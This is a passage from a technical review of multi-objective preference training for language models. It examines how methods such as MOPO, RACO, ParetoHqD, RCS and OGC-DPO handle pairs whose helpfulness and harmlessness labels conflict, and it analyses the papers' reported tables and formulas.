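Agnihotri and colleagues criticise other methods for reducing several objectives to a single score. But for any fixed λ, MOPO also maximises a single score, a weighted sum of winning probabilities. The difference is that the algorithm works out λ from a minimum, *b*. In practice, the user doesn't entirely choose *b* either. Because suitable values are unknown, MOPO periodically resets it to a developer-chosen fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. MOPO also applies the constraint to a pessimistic estimate of *P*₂, to allow for errors in limited data.

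One small test used three possible responses. Two of them conflicted, each better than the other on one objective, and both beat the third on both objectives. MOPO correctly learned to give those two equal probability. But the conflicting pair isn't needed to get this result. If a developer dropped it, the remaining data would show each of the two good responses beating the third, and by symmetry DPO would also treat them equally.

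The larger experiments included DPO on agreeing pairs as a baseline. The table gives average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on a normalised scale. PARM, a competing method, uses a single reward model that takes the preference weights as input.

| Starting model | DPO, agreeing pairs only | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
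| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO beat the baseline trained on agreeing pairs on both objectives for all five models, by 0.07 to 0.19. Standard deviations over five runs were mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, so chance probably doesn't explain most of these gaps. But the comparison changes both the training method and the data, and the paper doesn't include a run of MOPO on the agreeing pairs alone, which would have separated their effects.

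The MODPO column suggests that keeping the conflicting pairs helps only if the method uses them well. MODPO also trains on these pairs, but it clearly beat the agreeing-pairs baseline only on OpenChat and Mistral. When Agnihotri and colleagues added humour as a third objective for Zephyr, the agreeing-pairs model beat MODPO on all three, with 0.18 against 0.04 for helpfulness, 0.09 against −0.09 for humour and 0.11 against 0.08 for harmlessness. MOPO scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17, in the same order.

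### Adjusting the gradients

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps both labels on every pair and changes how the model is updated. Its method, RACO, starts from ordinary loss weighting. On each batch of pairs, it computes a DPO gradient *gᵢ* for each objective and sums the gradients using the preference weights to get *g*₀. If the gradients conflict, a step along *g*₀ may improve one objective and damage another, even when a nearby direction would improve both.

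RACO looks for that direction. It considers updates within a distance *c*‖*g*₀‖ of *g*₀, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1, and finds the one that does most for the objective that benefits least. The solution adds a correction to *g*₀ made from a mixture of the objectives' gradients, with proportions *pᵢ*. Left alone, this procedure can put most of the correction into an objective the user barely cares about. RACO therefore caps each proportion at the objective's preference weight:

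$$\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i),\qquad \tilde G=\sum_i\tilde p_i\,g_i,\qquad G_0=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}$$

The model then takes a step against *G*₀. If every pair agreed, the gradients would all be equal and the correction would only lengthen the step by a factor of 1 + *c*. On a single conflicting pair, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no step can improve both objectives. RACO's adjustments are useful because a batch contains many pairs, and some direction may improve both objectives across the batch.

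Chen and colleagues illustrate the cap with two prompts, both with conflicting pairs, and objective weights of 0.05 and 0.95. In their example, 69% of the first correction went to the objective with a weight of 0.05 when there was no cap. After 100 steps, the weighted loss was 0.27 without the cap and 0.22 with it. Plain loss weighting, which applies no correction, did best, reaching 0.20, the lowest possible value under the formula derived earlier (0.199 at a weight of 0.05).

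RACO's main theorem assumes smooth losses and a small enough step size. Under these assumptions, any point to which RACO converges is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the loss has zero slope. It is also Pareto-critical, so no small change to the parameters gives a first-order improvement on every objective at once. Loss weighting has the same critical points, so the theorem does not show that RACO converges to a better solution. Any advantage over loss weighting has to come from reaching a different critical point, or from having better parameters when training stops early. The bound on the speed of convergence becomes looser as *c* grows, because it contains 1/(1 − *c*²). The proof also assumes gradients from the full dataset, whereas the experiments used batches.

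RACO usually did better than loss weighting in experiments. One task used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with human labels for quality and automatic labels for conciseness that favoured the shorter summary. The labels conflicted on 60% of pairs. With unequal weights on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, loss weighting generally improved the more heavily weighted objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the outermost Pareto front across five weightings, on both this model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

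The measure of success makes this result less of an argument for conflicting pairs than it appears. For each objective, Chen and colleagues averaged σ(*d*) over 2,000 held-out pairs, where *d* is the log-probability of the preferred summary minus that of the other. On a conflicting pair, *d* for quality is the negative of *d* for conciseness, so the two values always add up to 1. If 60% of the held-out pairs also conflict, the two averages satisfy

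$$m_{\text{quality}}+m_{\text{conciseness}}=0.6+0.8\,a$$

where *a* is the average of σ(*d*) on the agreeing pairs. Conflicting pairs can move a model along the front on this measure, but a joint improvement must come from ranking the agreeing pairs more firmly.

Two other tasks used separate judges to score newly generated text. RACO had the better Pareto front for summary quality and faithfulness. On BeaverTails, Chen and colleagues trained four small models and used GPT-5.1 to compare their answers under RACO with those under loss weighting and AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons against each baseline. Its win rates were 47% to 71% with equal weights and fell as low as 43% with a helpfulness weight of 0.2. The judge's instructions put harmlessness first, which may explain the lower figures, since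 at that weighting RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness.

Chen and colleagues chose *c* separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, an adjustment that plain loss weighting doesn't have. Their results are evidence that a developer can handle conflicts better than loss weighting does. But they didn't train a model on only the 40% of Reddit pairs that agree, so the results don't show whether handling conflicts this way is better than removing the conflicting pairs.

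### Keeping the responses but not the pairs

A conflict between A and B needn't cause opposing updates if the two responses are used to train different models. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues train one model for each weighting of the objectives. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate single responses. No response is marked as rejected, so A can serve as an example for users who favour helpfulness and B for users who favour harmlessness.

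ParetoHqD scores every response in the dataset and collects those on the Pareto front. If there are too few, it sets them aside, finds the front of what remains, and repeats until it has enough. It then picks the responses that best match each weighting. Each weighting has a preference direction, a line that starts at the highest score on every objective, *r*ᵐᵃˣ, and passes through the point

$$W=r^{\min}+w\odot(r^{\max}-r^{\min})$$

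where *r*ᵐⁱⁿ contains the lowest scores and ⊙ multiplies objective by objective. The responses closest to the line become the training set.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 5 and helpfulness has a weight of 0.8. The line runs from (5, 5) through (4, 1). A is 0.24 from the line and B is 2.67 from it, so A is the better example. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, the distances swap. At equal weights, A, B and the dominated response C are all the same distance from the line. Distance alone can't rule out C, so the method identifies the front first.

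Gu and colleagues prefer directions to weighted sums partly because a weighted sum can miss good compromises. If three responses score (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2.5, 2.5), the balanced response is on the Pareto front, but every weighting gives one of the other two a higher sum. The equal-weight direction passes through the balanced response.

Training a model to imitate a small set of responses risks overfitting, so ParetoHqD has a second stage. For two objectives, it takes three models from the first stage, one for each objective and one that balances the two, and has them answer randomly chosen prompts. It then selects responses near the Pareto front again and trains each model on half as many examples as before. Gu and colleagues report that the method, with Llama 2 as the starting model, beat five baselines on two tasks, acting as a helpful assistant and summarizing Reddit posts.

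One weakness of ParetoHqD is that it compares responses to different prompts. An answer to an innocent question can easily score well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and so dominate a careful answer to a dangerous question. The selected data may therefore contain few of the prompts where the trade-off matters most. The method also discards most of the dataset, so its success supports keeping conflicting responses near the Pareto front but doesn't show that every conflicting pair should be kept.

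### When a conflict is only a mistake

Many conflicts between labels may be labelling errors rather than the real trade-offs that the arguments so far assume. If every comparison has a right answer, annotators make mistakes independently, and one annotator supplies each label, the agreement rates of 61% to 62% in BeaverTails imply that about 26% of labels are wrong. Roughly 38% of the pairs on which helpfulness and harmlessness really agree would then appear to conflict.

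Under the same assumptions, filtering makes the labels more accurate for pairs in which one response is truly better on both objectives. A single label is right about 74% of the time for these pairs, while labels that agree are right about 90% of the time. Loss weighting doesn't get this benefit. Averaged over many such pairs, its best σ(*z*) is about 0.74 at every weighting, so the label errors weaken the model's preference without shifting the trade-off. However, the filter would also keep 38% of the truly conflicting pairs, because one wrong label would make them appear to agree.

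Even a genuine conflict can be a poor use of training. At equal weights, the pair produces no update at first, and it can only adjust the odds between A and B, which may both be bad responses. It does not favour a better response such as D, a limitation SIPO tries to address. Some researchers who keep conflicts share these concerns. Gu and colleagues warn that examples with very different trade-offs can teach a single model conflicting patterns, and Chen and colleagues introduced their cap partly because weak or inconsistent preference signals made the correction unstable.

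Score differences could help separate real trade-offs from mistakes. If response A scores much higher on helpfulness and response B scores much higher on harmlessness, the conflict is probably real. If the scores are nearly tied on one objective, a small error could have created the conflict. A developer with scores for each response could drop only the doubtful conflicts, but neither the MOPO nor the RACO experiments test this.

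## How many pairs the dominance rule discards

How much this debate matters for a given dataset depends on how many of its pairs conflict. Li and colleagues counted the conflicting pairs in two datasets, and the shares differ widely:

| Dataset | Objectives | Conflicting pairs (%) | Expected from coin tosses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 | 53.83 | 50 |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86 | 75 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89 | 87.5 |
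| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94 | 93.75 |

The last column is a baseline, not a measurement. It assumes that each objective picks the better response by an independent coin toss and that ties never happen. Whichever response the first objective picks, each of the other *K* − 1 objectives picks the same one with probability one half, so

$$P(\text{all }K\text{ objectives agree})=2^{1-K}$$

That is 50% for two objectives, 25% for three and 6.25% for five. Every added objective halves the number of agreeing pairs.

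HelpSteer loses far less than this because its attributes tend to rise and fall together. A correct answer, for example, is usually helpful too. If the larger sets of objectives include the smaller ones, adding a fourth objective creates a conflict in only 4.6% of the pairs on which the first three agree, and adding a fifth creates one in 2.4% of the pairs on which the first four agree. If the objectives were independent, each addition would create a conflict in 50% of the remaining pairs.

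Li and colleagues argue that conflicting pairs are too common to discard. Their argument is reasonable for BeaverTails, where a filter would leave about 4,150 of their 9,000 training pairs. It is much weaker for HelpSteer, where dropping every conflict on all five attributes would still leave 82% of the data.

They also take the BeaverTails figure as a sign that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly, but it is barely above the baseline. If the score differences on two objectives follow a normal distribution with correlation *ρ*, the share of conflicting pairs is

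$$P(\text{conflict})=\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

A share of 53.83% corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12, which is weak.

The true correlation may be stronger, because random labelling errors pull the share towards 50%. If annotators get a fraction *e* of the labels wrong and *c* is the true share of conflicts, the observed share is

$$\tfrac12+\left(c-\tfrac12\right)(1-2e)^2$$

Under the assumptions in the previous section, the agreement rates in BeaverTails imply an error rate of about 26%. The true share of conflicting pairs would then be about 67%, and the correlation between the objectives about −0.5. So Li and colleagues may well be right about the objectives, even though the raw count is weak evidence for their claim.

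### Ties

A strict dominance filter discards ties as well as conflicts, so the share of conflicting pairs can badly understate the loss. Suppose two responses tie on each objective with probability *t*, and the objective otherwise favours either one with equal probability. If the objectives are independent,

$$P(\text{strict dominance})=2\left(\frac{1-t}{2}\right)^K,\qquad P(\text{conflict})=1-2\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^K+t^K$$

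The second formula subtracts the pairs in which no objective favours the first response and those in which no objective favours the second. Pairs that tie on every objective belong to both groups and are subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once.

With a tie rate of 40%, the formulas give:

| Objectives | Conflicting pairs (%) | Kept by the strict rule (%) | Kept by the "at least as good" rule (%) |
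|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 66 |
| 3 | 38 | 5 | 56 |
| 5 | 67 | 0.5 | 32 |

The looser rule here still requires a win on at least one objective, so the pairs missing from the table are those that tie on every objective.

Ties lower the share of pairs that conflict, but they also make the strict rule discard more pairs. With five objectives, a tie rate of 40% lowers the share of conflicts from 94% to 67% and the share of pairs the strict rule keeps from 6.25% to 0.5%. If a developer breaks ties at random, the figures return to 94% and 6.25%, because every label is then a fair coin toss.

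Li and colleagues don't state how they treated ties in their count, but they probably counted them as agreement rather than breaking them at random. A randomly broken tie would contradict another objective at least half the time, so a conflict share of 17.94% would mean that at most 36% of pairs had a tie on any of the five attributes. That is roughly 9% per attribute if ties are independent. But scores spread evenly over HelpSteer's five steps would tie 20% of the time, and scores that bunch together would tie more often. If ties do count as agreement, a strict filter on all five attributes would discard considerably more than 17.94% of HelpSteer.

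### The 582 conflicting pairs in SIPO

The main SIPO experiment seems to contradict these low HelpSteer figures. Li and colleagues used only correctness and verbosity, and they removed texts over the 512-token limit of one of their models and every pair tied on either attribute. This left 970 training pairs, yet they report using 582 conflicting ones. If all 582 came from the training set, 60% of its pairs conflict, more than three times the highest HelpSteer share in their table.

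Removing ties could explain the difference. A pair that ties on correctness or verbosity can't conflict on those two attributes, so removing it shrinks the dataset without removing any conflicts. In the example with a tie rate of 40%, 18% of all pairs conflict, compared with 50% of the pairs without ties.

The real figures fit together only if ties are very common. A pair that conflicts on correctness and verbosity also conflicts on the full set of five attributes, so such pairs make up at most 17.94% of HelpSteer. If they are also 60% of the untied pairs, no more than 30% of all pairs can be untied. A tie rate of about 45% on each attribute would be enough, ignoring any effect of the length limit.

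It seems more likely that Li and colleagues chose the proportion of conflicting pairs themselves, because 582 is exactly 60% of 970 and only about one in 97 possible counts is an exact multiple of 10%. They don't report how they composed this training set, but they may have used the same method as in a separate experiment, for which they built subsets with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% conflicting pairs.

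The corresponding BeaverTails figure, 2,500 conflicting pairs, is also a count of the pairs used. By comparison, 53.83% of the 9,000 training pairs would be about 4,850. Neither number is a good guide to how often a dataset's objectives conflict.

### Two figures for HelpSteer2

Xu and colleagues reported different figures for HelpSteer2 in the two versions of their reward-consistency paper. In 2025, they wrote that the winning response fails to beat the losing one on harmlessness in 40% of pairs. In 2026, they wrote that the winning response fails reward consistency on helpfulness and harmlessness in 60% of pairs. They don't explain the change in either version.

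Both figures could be right, because the 2026 wording covers two objectives. If they are, 20% of the pairs would pass on harmlessness but fail on helpfulness. This is possible even though the winning response is supposed to be the more helpful one, because a reward model's scores won't always match the human ratings behind the label.

However, the appendix in both versions describes a test of harmlessness alone, because the dataset's label already shows which response is more helpful. If both figures come from that test, at least one is wrong. They add up to 100%, so one version may have reported the share of pairs that pass as the share that fail.

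If both figures refer to harmlessness alone, it is unclear whether helpfulness and harmlessness tend to support or oppose each other in HelpSteer2. Under the normal model, a failure rate of 40% corresponds to a correlation of about +0.31 between the two objectives, and a rate of 60% to about −0.31.

A pair can fail even when the reward models agree. If the reward models for both objectives prefer the response labelled as rejected, the filter drops the pair, although swapping the labels would make it reward-consistent. RCS avoids this problem because it compares responses in both directions.

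### What resampling recovers

Resampling greatly reduces the loss when there are only two or three objectives, because RCS loses a prompt only if the sampled and original responses contain no agreeing pair. In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues report that with eight new samples per prompt, no prompts failed with two objectives and 30 failed with three. If they tested the 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts used for training, the failure rate with three objectives was 0.3%.

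The 2026 version extends the test to between 2 and 16 samples and adds conciseness as a fourth, more difficult objective. Xu and colleagues again find that failures become rarer with more samples. They conclude that RCS can build a dataset about as large as the original.

Independent objectives would behave in much the same way. With eight new samples and the two originals, there are ten responses to rank. For two objectives to disagree on every pair, harmlessness would have to rank the ten responses in exactly the reverse order of helpfulness. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders does that. With more objectives the counting is harder, but the failure rate still falls quickly:

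| New samples per prompt | Failures with two independent objectives (%) | Failures with three independent objectives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 26 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 6.1 |
| 8 | below 0.0001 | 0.15 |

With four independent objectives, two new samples lower the failure rate from 87.5% to 52%. These figures assume no ties.

For three objectives and eight samples, the baseline predicts about 15 failures in 10,000 prompts. Xu and colleagues' 30 would be twice as many, which suggests that their objectives conflict slightly more than independent ones. Both rates are tiny because ten responses make 45 pairs, and a prompt fails only if the objectives conflict on every pair.

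With three objectives, RCS would find an "agreeing" pair for more than 99.8% of prompts even if the reward scores were pure noise, so a low failure rate is weak evidence that the new pairs are good.

### Fifteen objectives

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of objectives. Among *n* responses there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of agreeing pairs under the coin-toss baseline is

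$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot 2^{1-K}=\frac{n(n-1)}{2^{K}}$$

When the number of objectives *K* is large, a developer needs roughly 2 to the power *K*/2 responses per prompt to expect one agreeing pair. Each extra objective multiplies that number by about 1.4. Fifteen objectives would require about 182 responses.

*STAGE* describes an attempt that left far fewer pairs. The team used 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each, or 120 pairs per prompt and 2.4 million in total. The large language model Qwen3-235B scored each response from 1 to 5 on each of the 15 objectives. After the team applied the dominance rule and some unspecified sampling constraints, fewer than 2,000 training pairs remained. That is less than 0.1% of the possible pairs, and enough to cover at most a tenth of the prompts.

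The coin-toss baseline predicts even fewer, about 146:

$$20{,}000\times120\times2^{-14}\approx146$$

It would be wrong to credit the whole difference to correlation between the objectives, because the *STAGE* filter accepts ties. If independent scores were spread evenly over the five steps, two responses would tie on an objective 20% of the time. One response would then be at least as good as the other on any one objective with probability 0.6. The expected number of surviving pairs becomes

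$$2.4\text{ million}\times2\times0.6^{15}\approx2{,}260$$

With a tie rate of 40%, it rises to about 22,800. Ties alone could therefore account for everything the team found.

The low count is also surprising because several of the 15 objectives overlap, such as helpfulness, accuracy, reasoning quality and question answering. This overlap should have preserved many more pairs, as it did in HelpSteer. The sampling constraints may have removed some of them. For example, if they allowed only one pair per prompt, a response that dominated several others would have produced only one training pair.

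Scoring errors may have removed other pairs. If the scorer puts the worse response ahead in 10% of comparisons, and these errors are independent, a response that is truly better on all 15 objectives would pass the dominance rule 21% of the time. With two objectives, it would pass 81% of the time.

Some comparisons may also be irrelevant to the prompt. *STAGE* notes that a mathematics question can't test ethical compliance, and uses a language model to mark which objectives each prompt can test. A developer could then apply the dominance rule only to the relevant objectives, so that a one-point difference on an irrelevant objective wouldn't disqualify a good pair.

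For their comparison with other methods, the team stopped using the filter and built pairs from two models of different sizes. For each of the 20,000 prompts, the chosen response came from the 235-billion-parameter model and the rejected response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. This gave every prompt a pair, but it relies on the larger model usually being better on every objective. The team writes that the pairs have usable margins across the 15 objectives but doesn't report how many would pass the dominance test.

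Xu and colleagues' option of requiring agreement on only some objectives would also keep more pairs. Requiring it on eight of the 15 raises the coin-toss prediction from 146 pairs to 18,750, but the chosen response can then be worse on any of the other seven.

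## Whether removing conflicts narrows the range of trade-offs

If the objectives agree on every pair, loss weighting and DPO soups should produce the same model at every weighting, as the earlier derivation showed. Several experiments test whether fewer conflicts narrow the range of trade-offs and whether a narrower range leaves anyone worse off. Their results are hard to compare because they measure three different outcomes: average quality, the lowest score on any objective, and steerability.

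Suppose one method scores (5, 5) on helpfulness and harmlessness at every weighting. Another scores (2, 6), (4, 4) and (6, 2) as the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1. The constant method has the higher average, 5 against 4, and neither of its scores falls below 5. But it cannot be steered, because a user who asks for more helpfulness gets the same answers. Most users would still prefer the constant method. A user would be better off with (6, 2) only if they put more than three quarters of the weight on helpfulness.

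### Training sets with 0 to 90% conflict

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. They drew equal-sized training sets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and plotted a front for each. Starting from Alpaca-7B, they tested DPO soups and MODPO on BeaverTails and HelpSteer. They then repeated the test of DPO soups on BeaverTails with Llama 2.

Keeping the sets the same size separates the effect of conflict from the effect of losing data. A real filter has both effects.

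As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the front moved steadily down in every combination. Average scores fell on all four objectives, more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. With DPO soups and 90% conflicting pairs, the front came close to the scores of the model before preference training. Llama 2 scored higher than Alpaca on both objectives but showed the same decline.

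With fewer conflicting pairs, the models were generally less steerable, as their scores covered a narrower range when the objective weights changed. Li and colleagues suggest that limiting conflicts makes the data less versatile and keeps the models from reaching high scores on a single objective.

A rough model, which isn't in the paper, accounts for both effects in DPO soups. Suppose that a dataset of agreeing pairs would add 1 point to both objectives. A dataset of conflicting pairs would add 1 point to the objective that supplies the labels and take 1 point from the other. If a share *c* of the pairs conflict, and averaging the models' parameters also averages their scores, the gains at a helpfulness weight of *w* are

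$$\text{helpfulness}=(1-c)+(2w-1)\,c,\qquad \text{harmlessness}=(1-c)-(2w-1)\,c$$

| Conflicting pairs (%) | Gains at *w* = 0 | Gains at *w* = 0.5 | Gains at *w* = 1 | Range of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 30 | (0.4, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| 60 | (−0.2, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | (1, −0.2) | 1.2 |
| 90 | (−0.8, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (1, −0.8) | 1.8 |

The agreeing pairs raise the whole Pareto front, and the conflicting pairs spread it out. At equal weights, the effects of the conflicting pairs cancel, so when 90% of pairs conflict, the averaged model is barely better than the untrained one.

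In this table, nobody loses from the narrower range, since (1, 1) is at least as good as every other entry on both objectives. But if conflicting pairs moved the scores by 2 points while agreeing pairs still moved them by 1, the helpfulness model would gain 1.3 points of helpfulness at 30% conflict and only 1 point at 0%. A user who cares only about helpfulness would then be worse off with the filtered data. This could realistically happen, because in the earlier filtering experiment the inconsistent pairs raised helpfulness about five times as much as the consistent pairs.

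The weighted-loss derivation implies that the front at 0% conflict should be a single point, but Li and colleagues describe the range only as tighter. Some spread could remain because they selected each model's best checkpoint using validation data, which may still have contained conflicts.

MODPO would normally avoid the collapse, because its margins come from reward models that have learned about the trade-off from other data, but that may not be the case here. Li and colleagues describe MODPO's reward models as DPO models trained on the other objectives' labels. If they trained these models on the same conflict-free subset, the margins would add no information beyond the main labels, and the best model would again be the same at every weighting.

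Label errors probably don't explain the lower fronts on BeaverTails. Under the assumptions used earlier for that dataset, 26% of labels are wrong and 67% of pairs truly conflict. Labels would then be right about 80% of the time on pairs that appear to conflict and 67% of the time on pairs that appear to agree, because many apparent agreements are real conflicts with one wrong label. Adding pairs that appear to conflict would therefore raise the share of correct labels, yet the front fell.

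### Putting a few conflicts back

Xu and colleagues started from the other end when they added slightly inconsistent pairs to their RCS data for UltraFeedback. Besides the 20% mixture mentioned earlier, they tested smaller shares:

| Inconsistent pairs added (%) | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.42 | 71.13 | 77.78 |
| 5 | 83.07 | 71.67 | 77.37 |
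| 10 | 82.11 | 73.04 | 77.58 |
| 20 | 75.00 | 74.28 | 74.64 |

When up to 10% is added, the changes are small enough to be chance. AdvBench has 520 requests, so the fall from 84.42% to 82.11% amounts to 12 more harmful answers. Going from 10% to 20% adds another 37 harmful answers, while helpfulness rises by only 1.24 points. Xu and colleagues recommend adding 5% to 10%.

The average is almost flat up to 10%, but the best amount to add depends on how much weight the user gives helpfulness. If we take the figures at face value, adding nothing is best when that weight is below about 55%, adding 10% is best from there to about 85%, and adding 20% is best above that.

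The share of conflicting pairs therefore acts like a preference weight, but only in one direction. In this training stage, every pair has only a helpfulness label, so each added conflicting pair pushes the model towards helpfulness. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, each conflicting pair had a label for both objectives and made the two models differ more.

Leaving helpfulness or harmlessness out of the consistency test also changed the trade-off in Xu and colleagues' truthfulness experiment. Across the two resulting models and the one from the full test, harmless rates span 17 points and helpfulness win rates span 5. None of the three models dominates another on those two measures.

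Dropping a requirement allows one kind of conflict into the data. Without the helpfulness requirement, for instance, RCS can choose a guarded response that is more truthful and more harmless than the rejected one but less helpful. A developer can therefore get a range of trade-offs from mostly consistent data by choosing which conflicts to allow, but each choice requires another training run.

### Buying one label at a time

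*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* assumes that the developer pays for every label. With its method, OGC-DPO, the developer can buy a pair's helpfulness label without the harmlessness label.

Training runs for six rounds. In each round, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and the method buys 300 labels. Reward models stand in for human annotators. The first round's purchases are random. After that, OGC-DPO estimates how much each label would change the model. For objective *k*, the expected DPO gradient is

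$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\mathcal{L}_k]=(q-p_k)\,\nabla z$$

Here *q* = σ(*z*) is the probability that the model in training prefers the first response, and *p_k* is the estimated probability that objective *k* favours it. A small add-on model trained on the labels bought so far produces this estimate. A label is worth little if the model already predicts it. OGC-DPO scores each label by multiplying the absolute value of *q* − *p_k* by a measure of novelty, which is lower when the gradient direction resembles those of labels already bought for the same objective. It buys the label with the highest score, updates the novelty measure and repeats.

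Conflicting pairs tend to score well under this rule because the model can never match both objectives, so at least one label always appears worth collecting. Suppose the first response is preferred with probability 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. If the model's probability *q* is 0.5, it is 0.4 away from both. If *q* rises to 0.9, it matches helpfulness but is 0.8 away from harmlessness. If both probabilities were 0.9 instead, neither label would be worth collecting once *q* reached 0.9.

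Conflicting pairs made up 50 to 60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO acquired on PKU-SafeRLHF (two objectives), 29 to 44% on UltraFeedback (four) and 58 to 80% on HelpSteer (five). The HelpSteer share is far above the 17.94% that Li and colleagues counted in the human ratings. Reward-model scores almost never tie, so even a tiny opposing difference counts as a conflict.

To test whether conflicting pairs help, the paper compares OGC-DPO with a version that skips them and uses the same budget on the other pairs. Skipping them lowered the average reward in all nine settings mentioned earlier (three models on each of three datasets). The largest drops were on PKU-SafeRLHF, for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the drops on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer were smaller.

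OGC-DPO beat random selection by 1.35 points for Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF (10.72 against 9.37). On HelpSteer, where scores were about 70, the margin was only 0.1 to 0.3 points for all three models.

The six comparisons on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer may also be weak evidence because most labels on these datasets may have been nearly random, whether or not the pairs conflicted. If the experiments followed the written formula, the simulated annotator preferred the first response with probability σ(*d*), where *d* is the difference in raw reward. Raw rewards on these two datasets are mostly between 0 and 1, though the paper multiplies them by 100 in its tables. In one example, an answer that correctly explains that neither bananas nor cabbages are clothing scores 0.81 for instruction following, and an answer that calls a banana clothing scores 0.16. The annotator would pick the better answer only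 66% of the time. With a gap of 0.02, like one in the HelpSteer examples, that falls to 50.5%. PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't have this problem, because differences of 10 points or more are common there.

### Why conflicts helped in one test and hurt in another

The PKU-SafeRLHF results and the experiment by Li and colleagues support opposite conclusions about average quality, even though both concern helpfulness and harmlessness. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

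OGC-DPO often needs only one of a conflicting pair's labels. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* gives the example of a request for help with a phishing website. One response refuses and offers guidance on collecting data legitimately, and it scores 11.81 for helpfulness and 12.31 for harmlessness. The other only refuses, and it scores −5.06 and 18.50. A dominance filter would discard this pair, although the first response scores about 17 points higher on helpfulness and only about 6 points lower on harmlessness. The first response has the higher weighted sum unless harmlessness gets more than 73% of the weight.

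If the current model favours the bare refusal, its preference is far from the helpfulness label and close to the harmlessness label. OGC-DPO would then tend to obtain only the helpfulness label, and the pair would teach the model to offer an alternative. Loss weighting with both labels and equal weights would have no effect on this pair at the start of training. OGC-DPO thus appears to use conflicts to improve the model on whichever objective it currently meets less well.

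The starting models may also matter. OGC-DPO's Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions and gave many bare refusals, so it could improve a lot by learning from pairs that favour a fuller answer. Similarly, the harmless model in Xu and colleagues' filtering experiment needed to become less guarded.

Another difference is that Li and colleagues varied only the number of conflicting pairs in the training set, whereas OGC-DPO selects pairs expected to be informative. The paper also shows conflicts of little value, such as two near-identical refusals to give out a senator's home address. One scores 0.25 points higher on helpfulness, and the other scores 2.69 points higher on harmlessness. A filter removes pairs like this along with the phishing pair.

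But the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of conflict and informativeness. When the filtered version skips a conflicting pair, it has to label a pair that its selection rule scores lower, so some loss is likely whatever the reason for skipping. A better control would exclude equally high-scoring pairs without regard to conflict.

Average reward can hide a change in the trade-off. With Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, OGC-DPO averaged 8.71 and random selection 8.27, but the weaker objective scored 7.66 under OGC-DPO and 3.79 under random selection. With two objectives, these figures imply that the stronger one scored about 9.8 under OGC-DPO and 12.8 under random selection. Most of the change was therefore a shift from one objective to the other. With Qwen, however, both objectives improved.

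The comparison without conflicts covers only average reward, so it doesn't show whether the lowest-scoring objective also got worse. It doesn't test steerability either, because every OGC-DPO model was trained with equal weights.

### When the objectives themselves barely conflict

Filtering changes the training data but not users' objectives. A narrow Pareto front could also arise because there is little trade-off between the objectives themselves. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports such a case. Its method, MAESTRO, uses reinforcement learning on reward scores and needs no preference pairs.

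MAESTRO trains one model whose prompt states the weights, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The training reward for each response is the weighted sum of its reward scores. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over numbers that add up to one. At each step, the method shifts this distribution towards weights that give low training rewards, then trains the model on weights drawn from it.

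The purpose is to protect the worst-served weighting, whose losses an average can hide. If a change to the model raises the weighted score by 1 point for 90% of sampled weightings and lowers it by 1 point for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.8 points, even if the losing weightings were already the worst served.

To see how strongly two objectives conflict, Lee and colleagues scored the model's responses before training it for either one. The share of conflicting pairs below is 100% minus the agreement rate they report.

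| Task and objectives | Conflicting pairs (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 74.0 | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails: harmlessness, helpfulness | 73.9 | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails: humour, helpfulness | 64.4 | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF: humour, helpfulness | 61.7 | −0.35 |
| Reddit summaries: quality, faithfulness | 56.4 | −0.19 |
| Reddit summaries: quality (second reward model), faithfulness | 56.2 | −0.19 |

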